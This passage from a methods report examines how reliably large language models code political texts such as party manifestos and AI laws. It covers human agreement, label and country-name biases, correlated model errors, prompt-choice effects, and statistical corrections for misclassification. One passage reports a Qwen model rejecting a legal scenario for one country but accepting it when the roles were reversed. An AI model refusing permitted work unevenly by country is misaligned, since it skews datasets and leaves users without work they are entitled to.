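Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one person's answers and checked whether the other two people agreed. On the seven more reliable questions, the models matched the set-aside answers 89 percent of the time when the other two people agreed and 66 percent when they disagreed. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that divided people, where the chance that two randomly drawn model answers differed rose from about 8 to 25 percent.

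If unclear instructions cause these disagreements, clearer instructions should reduce them. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a question about references to an adversary's domestic politics. They rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and advice on mixed cases. Alpha between the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between those coders and several recent models was between 0.54 and 0.64. But two small, older models did worse with the more detailed codebook.

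The researchers also had 165 online workers each code 20 texts for one of the studies. The workers agreed less with the three original coders than the models did. For simple questions, a recent model therefore looks like a better substitute for a careful coder than an untrained online worker. Benoit and colleagues' earlier results with crowds depended on screening workers and averaging many answers, so the comparison does not show that models would beat a well-run crowd.

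Matching human reliability is a low standard when the human coders are unreliable. On a question about emotive rhetoric, the three human coders had an alpha of −0.02, slightly worse than chance. A model that agreed with them only as well as they agreed with each other would be useless for measuring emotive rhetoric. The coders were the paper's own authors and were untrained, so they probably set a lower standard than a trained team would have.

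Nakamura and colleagues had to reconstruct most of the codebooks from the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5. That could favour the models if instructions drafted by a model are easier for models to follow, but the main findings held when they used three original codebooks. Even with equal agreement, the models' errors could still lean in one direction.

### Why both results can be right

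The two experiments' results are similar after correcting for chance. The best ManifestoBench result, 48.4 percent, becomes a kappa of about 0.47, because chance agreement is low with 56 codes. The average alpha between people across Nakamura and colleagues' 14 questions is about 0.45. On a yes-or-no question with evenly divided answers, that would correspond to agreement on about 72 percent of texts. Most of the difference between 72 and 48 percent therefore comes from the number of possible answers.

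Judging the models against old labels probably explains some of their other errors. During training, coders learn conventions that may never be written into the codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook that sorts politicians' statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes the outcome. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

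A model with a prompt is in a similar position to those independent coders. When it disagrees with a Manifesto Project label, it may have misread the sentence, but it may also lack a rule that the original coder learned from a supervisor. We could test this by giving new human coders the ManifestoBench prompt and the same isolated sentences. If they also matched the project's codes about half the time, the models would look no worse than people with the same information.

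Tai and Li propose a check that takes less work than recoding everything. For each common type of disagreement, a researcher reads five to ten examples and decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the codebook was unclear, or the reference label was wrong. Some cases need a new decision about the concept itself, which rewording cannot settle. When they tried this on two codebooks, rewriting the unclear rules made the errors they had identified less common in new texts. Only some of the improvements carried over to another model.

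The purpose of the codes determines which experiment is the better guide. A researcher who wants to add new elections to the Manifesto Project's data needs codes that match the old ones, and a model that matches them 48 percent of the time would damage the series. Researchers who study AI safety regimes with a new codebook have no old series to match. If they ask a few clear questions about each duty, Nakamura and colleagues' results are the better guide, although the texts in that experiment were not laws. If they copy the Manifesto Project's design and give each provision one of 50 or more codes, they should expect results closer to ManifestoBench's.

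### Familiar words and written definitions

Agreement with human coders also does not show that a model followed the codebook. The model may have relied on the usual meaning of a code's name, which fails when a study defines a familiar word in an unusual way. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest". One dataset of political events counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, while another explicitly excludes them. A model that relied on the usual meaning of "protest" would code these rallies the same way for both datasets.

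Halterman and Keith devised several tests of whether models rely on the definitions of codes. In one, they replaced the names of codes with uninformative ones such as "LABEL_1". In another, they swapped the names so that each was attached to a different definition. Neither change should affect a coder who relies on the definitions, but the two models they tested did worse. They also added a rule that a category did not apply if the text mentioned an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into some of the texts. The models often failed to apply the rule correctly.

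The models made similar mistakes without any tricks. The Manifesto Project's codebook excludes education from the welfare category and gives it a category of its own, but one model still answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)" for a statement supporting more money for education. On English-language manifestos, with subcategories included, the two models' F1 scores were only 0.14 to 0.21 out of 1. Training one of them on human-coded examples raised its score to 0.38. Some mismatches came from errors in the human labels. Halterman and Keith checked 62 manifesto examples by hand and judged about five of the project's own labels to be wrong.

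*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the swapping test. It measured how often a small model, Mistral-7B, followed the new definitions and how often it gave the answer that was correct before the swap.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% |
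| Manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

In the remaining cases, the model chose another code or gave an invalid answer. Training on human-coded examples made both models in this part of the study keep the original meaning more often on all three sets of texts. It clearly increased their use of the new definitions in only one of the six combinations of model and text set, by two percentage points. A trained model such as ManifestoBERTa could likewise improve its score by learning past coders' habits, including their mistakes.

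Showing a model similar texts with their codes has a comparable effect. When Mishra and colleagues added such examples to Mistral-7B's prompt, its F1 score on manifestos rose from 0.40 to 0.55. On manifestos and political violence, choosing the most common code among the retrieved examples achieved 74 to 93 percent of the improvement, with no language model reading the text. When the researchers changed the examples' codes, the model's answers changed too. In a study of AI law, examples from 2023 could therefore lead a model to assign an old code to a new kind of rule.

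These experiments used small models, most of them from 2024, and stronger models may follow definitions better. Swapping names is also an odd test for any coder, since a person who read that "peace" meant higher taxes might assume a printing error and ignore it. The test shows that these models favour familiar meanings when a codebook contradicts them, but it does not measure how well they follow a narrow, sensible definition. The education and elephant examples test this more directly, because they require the model to obey an exception while the code keeps its ordinary meaning.

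Many terms in AI law have legal definitions that differ from their ordinary meaning. In the EU's AI Act, whether a system is "high-risk" depends on its listed use or its role in a regulated product, so a dangerous system can fall outside the definition. A model that relied on the ordinary meaning could code a law's scope incorrectly. It might also treat "high-risk" in the EU and "high-impact" in South Korea as the same category because the phrases sound alike, which would make the two regimes look more similar than they are.

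### Party and country names

Names in the text can influence models as well as people. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's experiment with two GPT models and two Llama models. They showed each model the same 200 Austrian statements on immigration five times, once without a party name and once with each of four party names.

The Greens' name made the models 46 percentage points more likely to code a statement as positive about immigration, compared with 22 points for human coders. The 46-point figure comes from the analysis closest to the one used for people. In a more cautious analysis, the effect on the models was 14 points. The names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also changed the models' codes, although they had no measurable effect on people.

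Vallejo Vera and Driggers also reanalysed the human coders' answers. They found that the name of the radical-right Freedom Party made people more likely to code a statement as negative, in line with the party's reputation. This corrects the impression that the name pushed them the other way. The models also shifted towards negative codes, by 17 points in the cautious analysis.

Most evidence on the effect of country names comes from tasks other than coding. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate two policies from 0 to 100, changing only which government was said to support them. One policy was a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents, a subject fairly close to AI safety law.

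| Average rating of the two policies | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |

DeepSeek's ratings showed no clear difference between countries until Chupilkin asked for a short justification with each one. The averages then fell to 61.5 for China and 47.8 for Russia, compared with about 75 for the United States and the EU. Researchers who ask a model to explain its codes so that they are easier to check could therefore change the codes.

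*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found a related effect in four models, including an earlier DeepSeek model. The models agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to a person from China. Both experiments measured approval, which is much more open to opinion than whether a law says "shall". A government's reputation can also be a legitimate reason to doubt that a policy will work, but not to code the same sentence differently.

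*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem by testing models on legal tasks. It gave seven models imaginary violations of international law, swapped the countries involved, and asked the models to identify the violation, rate its severity or argue for one side. Another model then scored how unevenly each pair of answers treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. All seven models were less even-handed for countries in conflict or tension than for fictional or uncontested countries, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Three of them were most uneven in legal classification, the task most like coding.

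Hiding the country names from the scoring model hardly changed the results, so they probably did not come from how that model responded to the names. But answers also varied considerably when Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening sentence. Some of the unevenness was therefore ordinary inconsistency, so the comparison with uncontested countries is better evidence of a name effect than the raw scores.

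Researchers who replace country names would be safer using "Country 1" than an invented name, because even invented names can carry associations. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports ratings of eight imaginary countries. A Qwen model rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest, while a Mistral model rated "Bretherland" higher.

Removing the country's name may not be enough, because a model can recognise a well-known law from its wording and may have other information about the country. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, asked models to reproduce expert ratings of political institutions in 171 countries from the countries' names alone. JEV, a commercial model designed to choose between fixed answers, came closer to the experts' ratings than GPT-4o had in earlier research. A model could use such background knowledge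 to interpret an ambiguous provision. The text of a country with a reputation for strict regulation would then be coded as stricter than it is.

### What is repeated, reduced or new

The table compares the main failures of human manifesto coding with the evidence on models.

| Failure | With LLM coders |
|---|---|
| Confusing neighbouring categories | Repeated |
| Disagreeing about ambiguous texts | Repeated, often on the same texts |
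| Reading a text in light of the party's name | Repeated, and stronger in the models tested |
| Having a different coder for each country | Reduced, because one model can code them all |
| Coding each text only once | Reduced, because more codings are cheap |
| Using outdated categories or the wrong documents | Unchanged |
| Keeping a code's familiar meaning after its definition changes | New as a documented failure, at least in small models |
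| Refusing a task for one country but not another | New |

In 22 percent of the pairs involving countries in conflict or tension, one Qwen model in Abboud and colleagues' experiment rejected the scenario for one country but accepted it when the roles were reversed. Similar rejections during coding could leave a dataset with more missing codes for some countries than for others. A researcher who treated missing codes as "no" would then make the rules of the countries with more missing codes look weaker.

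Using one model to code every country's texts avoids differences between national specialists, but the model's errors can still affect countries differently. If it codes 27 percent of statements about incentives as regulation, a strategy with 100 such statements will have about 27 wrongly coded, while one with 10 will have about three.

The language of a text may also matter. In Li and Fang's shared sample, all eight models matched the project's codes less often for Greek manifestos than for English ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the code for 33 percent of Greek quasi-sentences and 45 percent of English ones, but it identified the correct domain equally well in both languages, so poor Greek is an unlikely explanation. The Greek sample may contain harder codes, or the Greek coders may have followed different conventions. To separate these explanations, several people would have to recode the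 same Greek texts. A study that used a model to compare AI laws in Korean, Chinese and English would need the same check in each language.

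## How can LLM coding hide unreliability?

Researchers learned how unreliable manifesto coding was by having several people code the same text. A language model can code a text ten times in minutes. The ten versions often agree more closely than human coders do, but they all come from the same coder, so their agreement doesn't show that different coders would agree.

### Agreement with itself

Suppose 30 of the 100 provisions in an AI law require companies to test their models, and another 10 exempt some companies from testing. An LLM coder mistakes the exemptions for testing requirements, and its codes are identical in all ten runs. The observed disagreement is zero, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1, but every run puts the share of provisions that require testing at 40 percent instead of 30.

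Repeated runs of one model aren't independent coders, because they share the same training and blind spots. A high alpha between them shows only consistency, the weakest form of reliability. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, can raise alpha without improving the coding.

*Governance Genome Explorer* (Lin, 2026), a website that maps 2,021 statements on AI governance, reports an average alpha of 0.942. The three "coders" were all Anthropic's Claude, given three versions of the prompt, and no person coded the statements. The test shows that rewording the questions and moving the reference points on the scale hardly affected the scores, but it can't show whether a person would have given similar ones. Lin warns users not to treat the scores as expert judgment, yet still compares this alpha with the usual thresholds of 0.67 and 0.80, which Krippendorff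 meant for independent coders.

*Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) recommends running the same prompt at least 25 times. When GPT-4 coded 200 articles for police presence at protests, the intraclass correlation between runs, another measure of consistency, was 0.934, which is excellent under the guideline the paper follows. For the size of the protest it was 0.518. A model must be able to reproduce its own answers to be reliable, but that alone doesn't make it reliable, so the low figure is more useful than the high one.

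Other researchers describe such figures more carefully. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports alphas of 0.97 to 0.98 over ten runs for two models that predicted people's survey answers. It presents them as a measure of consistency between runs, not of agreement with the answers people gave.

A model can code consistently and still code badly. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), three models each coded the same material ten times. Their kappas varied little, with standard deviations below 0.04, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa never rose above 0.47. All three models also underused the code "expressing concerns", applying it 32 to 43 times compared with 50 in the human reference labels, and more runs would not have corrected this.

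*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding 2026) found the same problem on hard exam questions with four possible answers. Students put each question to a model 50 times. In 77 percent of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. For every model and test, consistent answers were still more likely to be right than inconsistent ones. The questions were much harder than deciding whether a typical provision is binding, so the error rate for coding laws should be lower.

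### Stable totals, unstable labels

A model's overall accuracy can stay the same while many of the codes it assigns change. Li and Fang raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7 for three of the cheaper models in their manifesto benchmark, at two levels of reasoning. Across the six comparisons, 24 to 36 percent of the assigned codes changed, but accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. They also reversed the order in which GPT-5.4-nano's prompt listed the codes within each policy domain, which changed 24 percent of the codes it assigned and moved its accuracy by 0.3 points.

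Accuracy barely moves because new errors replace old ones. For 1,000 sentences, the GPT-5.4-nano result could have come about like this:

| Change after reversing the list | Sentences |
|---|---|
| From a wrong code to the right one | 50 |
| From the right code to a wrong one | 47 |
| From one wrong code to another | 144 |
| Total changed | 241 |

Li and Fang ran each temperature setting only once, so some codes might have changed even if they had repeated the same setting.

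These changes matter when a study compares countries. Suppose a model codes 100 provisions from each of two countries and classifies half of each set as binding. In a second run, it moves ten of country A's provisions from voluntary to binding and ten of country B's from binding to voluntary. Half of these changes correct errors and half introduce them. Accuracy and the combined share of binding provisions stay the same, but country A's share is now 60% and country B's is 40%, a gap of 20 points. Researchers can detect this only if they save the codes from every run and recalculate the gap each time.

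### Different models, same mistakes

Researchers can use several models as coders, but the models may not be independent. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, had eight models from five companies code 13,166 passages from interviews in one organisation. When each model applied a codebook it had written itself, alpha between its own runs averaged 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model. When different models used one shared codebook, alpha between them was about 0.69. The codebooks differed, so the comparison is rough, but 0.69 is the more useful figure for a researcher. Even that may overstate reliability, since models can agree on a wrong answer.

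*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, presumably to people too. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Researchers who choose the most accurate models will therefore tend to choose ones that make the same mistakes.

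Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the other models. Less accurate models then scored too well, because mistakes they shared with the key counted as correct. A researcher who checks a cheap LLM coder against an expensive one will probably overestimate the cheap one's accuracy for the same reason.

The pattern also appears in legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

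Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The calculation uses a standard formula from survey research:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

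Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Three models with the same correlation would give 1.7 votes.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Ambiguous sentences explain only part of this. Even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

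People's errors are correlated too, but apparently less strongly. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three such datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites earlier research that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. In manifesto coding, all eight of Li and Fang's models made the same mistake most often, so a majority vote would often have confirmed it.

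### Choosing the model and the prompt

Researchers who code texts with an LLM choose a model, prompt and settings, and usually report the results of only one combination. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often that choice leads to a wrong conclusion. The name comes from "p-hacking", which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

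They took 37 coding tasks from earlier social science studies, including several on party manifestos, and had 18 models code the texts using five to seven prompts per task. They then split the texts into two groups, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, and tested whether a code was significantly more common in one group. Different splits gave 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the human labels supported. A researcher who asks whether binding rules are more common in one country's laws than in another's is running the same kind of test.

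| Error | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missing a difference | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finding a difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally, so for GPT-4o it is (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31 percent. The smallest Llama model did barely better than random labels.

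The usual signs of quality did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. More accurate models led to fewer of them on average, but for some tasks the risk of a wrong conclusion was above 50 percent even with F1 scores over 0.93 out of 1. High agreement between human coders did not predict a low risk either. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41 percent on average. Such errors are especially serious for research on convergence, which depends on measuring how far apart countries are.

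A dishonest researcher could easily produce a false finding by choosing a convenient combination of model and prompt. With 18 models and at least five prompts, there were at least 90 combinations. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a significant result. For 98 percent of those with a real difference, at least one combination hid it, and for 68 percent at least one reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, a false finding was possible in 70 percent of cases.

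The 31 percent figure doesn't measure the risk for a study done today, because the newest models in the experiment date from 2025 and stronger ones would probably do better. The test is also strict about the 0.05 threshold. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusions count as opposite even though the evidence is almost the same. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold but also occurred far from it.

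Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies, which differed in how they chose texts for people to label, how they used those labels and how they picked the model. Using only 100 human labels, without the model, cut false findings to around 10 percent. Mixing human and model labels without correction left them at 30 percent or more. Statistical corrections also reduced false findings, but they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than uncorrected mixing did. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of error was about 20 percent.

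They also recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts before seeing any results, and report every combination they try. Announcing the choice in advance prevents cherry-picking, but an honest researcher could still choose a bad combination. Reporting results from several combinations would show whether the finding depends on that choice.

The choice of model matters even more if the model also writes the codebook. Tamme and colleagues gave eight models the same interviews and instructions, and the resulting codebooks averaged between 15 and 25 codes, depending on the model. A researcher who used only one model would not see the distinctions that another drew.

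### Reviewers who have seen the answer

Many projects have a person check the model's codes. A reviewer who sees a code before deciding may drift towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a person working alone would agree with the model on 75 percent of provisions. If that person instead reviews the model's codes, accepting half without much thought and judging the other half independently, agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 87.5 percent, even though the coding is no better.

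In 2025, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara tested how a model's suggestions affect human labeling by showing them to some online workers but not others. Workers who saw the suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. The model looked more accurate when the researchers scored it against labels made with its help. The tasks were subjective, so the effect may be weaker for a plain question such as whether a law sets a deadline.

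AI governance researchers also use this kind of review. In Gaikwad and colleagues' study of American state documents, a researcher checked every retained model code against its source. This can catch codes that the text doesn't support, but it can't show which code the researcher would have chosen without seeing the model's.

Reviewers can avoid the problem by coding a sample before they see the model's answers. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, the first author coded 125 posts without seeing the codes three models had given. The human and model codes matched about 87 percent of the time. Many of the posts were chosen because the models had disagreed on them, so agreement on ordinary posts may well be higher.

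Recording where people relied on a model also helps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* states whether a person extracted each record alone, with AI, or with AI and translation. Other researchers can then recode some records of each kind and compare the error rates.

### Models that change between waves

Companies update the models they host and eventually withdraw them. A study that codes AI laws in 2024 and again in 2026 may therefore use a different model each year, and any difference in how the models code the laws will look like a change in policy.

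Switching to a better model can distort measured convergence as much as switching to a worse one. Suppose country A's law has 20 reporting duties per 100 provisions and country B's has 10, and neither law changes. The 2024 model finds 60 percent of these duties, so the countries score 12 and 6. The 2026 model finds 90 percent, so they score 18 and 9. Both scores are more accurate, but the gap between them has grown from six points to nine, and a researcher would report that the countries had diverged.

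High consistency can make researchers overlook this risk. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) found that repeated runs of a model gave identical ratings of fans' comments 87 percent of the time. It concluded that any later change in the ratings must reflect what fans write, not drift in the measurement. But repeated runs of one model can't show how its successor would rate the same comments, or whether the model makes different errors when people start writing about new subjects.

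Researchers sometimes can't tell which version of a model they used. Ding's students did not record the exact versions of their models or the dates of their runs, and that information is now lost. Ding repeated the main comparison on 48 questions with dated model versions and again found that the larger model was more consistent but no more accurate.

*Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) includes a fixed copy of its labels because hosted models can change without notice. This lets others repeat the analysis, though not the coding. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o available, plans to recode all its posts if further tests favour a different model. A study of AI laws should likewise recode its 2024 texts if it uses a different model for the 2026 texts. Models with public weights make it easier to code both sets with the same model, because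 researchers can keep a copy.

A model's settings need the same care as its version. When Tamme and colleagues reduced how much the same Gemini model could reason, alpha between its runs rose from 0.76 to 0.82 and some of its codes changed.

### Using disagreement to find hard passages

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, but their disagreements can help researchers improve the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree most about texts that also divide people. They propose that people first code a small random sample and rewrite any unclear rules. Several models then code more texts, and people read the ones on which the models differ. The researchers keep revising the codebook until clearer rules no longer settle the disagreements. For most of the models tested, small changes to the prompt also altered the codes more often on texts that divided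 people, so even one model can help to find hard cases.

Normally only one person codes each manifesto, so the Manifesto Project has no comparable list of hard cases. Running several models over the same manifestos would be cheap and would show which sentences most need a second human reader.

Some passages will be ambiguous under any codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range that covers both readings. If 60 of a law's 200 provisions are clearly binding, 110 are clearly voluntary and 30 could be either, the share of binding provisions is between 30 and 45 percent. So that people don't have to judge every text, they estimate the number of ambiguous texts from disagreement between models, then correct the estimate using a random sample that people have checked. The range still depends on the clear provisions being coded correctly.

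In Kohli's data, the nine models' majority answer was wrong for 280 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. About 251 of those errors were among the 681 pairs on which at least one model disagreed. Someone who reread those pairs would see 90 percent of the errors, compared with 68 percent for the same number of pairs chosen at random. This targeting helps, but it requires rereading two-thirds of the material.

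How much the models disagreed about a pair also correlated only weakly (0.30) with how much people did. The other 29 errors were in pairs on which all nine models agreed, so checking disagreements would not find them. To estimate how common such errors are, people also have to code a random sample of the passages on which all the models agree, without seeing the models' answers.

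## How does coding error distort a measure of convergence, and can it be corrected?

Random coding errors make countries' laws look more alike than they are. If coders make more of these errors in a later year, the countries will appear to converge even if their laws haven't changed.

### How random errors shrink a gap

Suppose coders decide whether each provision of a country's AI law is binding. They give the wrong answer at a rate e, whether the correct answer is yes or no. If p is the true share of binding provisions, the coders will on average mark (1 − e)p of all provisions correctly as binding and another e(1 − p) wrongly:

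observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one country's observed share from another's removes the first e:

observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

Coders with a 15 percent error rate will therefore find 70 percent of the true gap, and those with a 25 percent error rate will find half of it. At 50 percent, every country will look the same because the coding is no better than chance.

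Imagine that 60 percent of country A's provisions and 20 percent of country B's were binding in both 2023 and 2026. The 2023 coders had an error rate of 15 percent. The 2026 team had less training and an error rate of 25 percent.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share, both years | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Observed share, 2023 | 57% | 29% | 28 points |
| Observed share, 2026 | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

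A researcher would report that the gap had fallen by more than a quarter. Errors pull every share towards 50 percent, much as they pulled manifesto scores towards the centre, and B's share moves more because it starts further from 50 percent. When the comparison is among more than two countries, the standard deviation of their shares shrinks by the same factor as the gap.

Coding more provisions makes the false convergence more convincing. With 200 provisions per country, the eight-point fall has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so a researcher might attribute it to chance. With 1,000, the standard error is about 2.5 points, and the fall becomes statistically significant. Standard errors like those in *CMP Random Error Estimates* show how uncertain a score is, but they don't correct it.

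Better coding can also hide real convergence. If the true gap halves from 40 points to 20 while the error rate falls from 25 to 5 percent, the observed gap falls only from 20 points to 18.

Coders may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, use a formula that allows for this. Here q₁ is the share of binding provisions that coders recognise, and q₀ is the share of other provisions that they correctly reject:

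observed share = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)p

The observed gap now equals the true gap multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1. Suppose coders start to interpret "binding" more broadly, so that q₁ rises from 80 to 90 percent and q₀ falls from 90 to 80 percent. The observed gap between A and B stays at 28 points, but both countries' observed shares rise by ten points. The researcher would correctly find no convergence but wrongly conclude that both countries had become stricter.

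### More than two codes

With three or more codes, researchers need a misclassification matrix like the one Mikhaylov and colleagues built for manifestos. Suppose coders distinguish three levels of bindingness and often mistake voluntary provisions for "comply or explain":

| Correct code | Coded voluntary | Coded comply or explain | Coded mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 70% | 25% | 5% |
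| Comply or explain | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Mandatory | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The observed share of code k adds up what coders put there from every correct code j:

sₖ = Σⱼ pⱼ Mⱼₖ

Here pⱼ is the true share of code j, and Mⱼₖ is the entry in row j and column k.

| | A, true | A, observed | B, true | B, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 20% | 21% | 60% | 47% |
| Comply or explain | 20% | 20% | 20% | 28% |
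| Mandatory | 60% | 59% | 20% | 25% |

The gaps for voluntary and mandatory provisions have shrunk, but an eight-point gap has appeared for "comply or explain", which both countries use equally often, because B has more voluntary provisions that coders can misread as such. When the same matrix applies to both countries, the sum of the differences across all codes cannot grow, and here it falls from 80 points to 68. But a study that reports only one code can still find a difference that does not exist.

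### When errors differ between countries

Error rates may differ because a separate specialist codes each country, because an LLM coder handles one language better than another, or because one country's documents are vague strategies and the other's are statutes. Errors can then create divergence as easily as convergence. In this table, no country changes its law:

| True shares, A and B | Error rates in 2023 | Error rates in 2026 | Observed gap | Apparent result |
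|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 15% and 15% | 15% and 5% | 28 → 34 points | Divergence |
| 20% and 20% | 5% and 25% | 5% and 5% | 12 → 0 points | Convergence |
| 20% and 20% | 5% and 5% | 5% and 25% | 0 → 12 points | Divergence |

In the second row, the two countries' laws were identical all along. They seem to converge because B's coders improved.

A model can have very different error rates on similar material. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict which of two chatbots' answers people would prefer. The factor q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.43 for one pair of chatbots, 0.31 for another and 0.14 for a third. At those rates, a true gap of 40 points would appear as 17, 12 or 6. A model's error rates may vary less between countries' laws, because each of these estimates comes from only 40 to 50 comparisons and people's preferences are probably harder to predict than whether a provision is binding.

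Calculating one alpha for a whole study can hide the problem. Suppose ten countries contribute equal numbers of provisions. In nine of them 40 percent of provisions are binding, and in the tenth 20 percent are. Two coders work independently, and each miscodes 2 percent of provisions. In 2026 they have to use a poor translation of the tenth country's law, and their error rate for that country rises to 25 percent.

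| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, all ten countries | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Alpha, tenth country only | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Observed gap between the tenth country and the others | 19 points | 5 points |

Both pooled alphas pass the usual threshold of 0.80, yet the tenth country seems to have almost caught up. Calculating alpha separately for each country and year would expose the problem here, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that both coders make or show the direction of the errors.

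### Reversing the errors

If researchers know the error rate, they can solve the first formula for the true share:

p = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

For A in 2023, this gives (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.60. The other three observed shares also return to their true values, and the gap is 40 points in both years. When the two kinds of mistake have different rates, the formula becomes:

p = (observed share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

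Chen and colleagues call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With several codes, researchers invert the misclassification matrix instead. This requires six error rates for three codes and 3,080 for 56 codes, which is another reason to prefer questions with few answers.

The method needs the right error rates for each country and year. Suppose a researcher knows only that the coders' error rate averaged 20 percent over the two years and uses that figure throughout. The corrected gap would be 47 points in 2023 and 33 in 2026. The correction would increase the false convergence from 8 points to 13.

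Researchers usually have to estimate error rates from a small sample, and dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies any random error. At an error rate of 25 percent, the division doubles the standard error even if the researcher knows the rate exactly. In Chen and colleagues' chatbot data, the 90 percent confidence intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. The formula can also give impossible answers. If coders with a 15 percent error rate mark 10 percent of provisions as binding, the "corrected" share is −7 percent.

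### Correcting with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the error rates separately. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, trace the method to work by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023 and note that survey statisticians already used the same estimator for averages. An LLM codes every provision, and an expert codes a random sample without seeing the LLM's answers. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0:

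corrected share = LLM's share for all provisions + average of (expert's code − LLM's code) in the sample

Suppose each country has 1,000 provisions in each year, the LLM makes mistakes at the rates in the first example, and an expert codes 100 provisions per country and year. A typical sample would look like this:

| | LLM's share | Binding provisions the LLM missed | Others it marked as binding | Correction | Corrected share |
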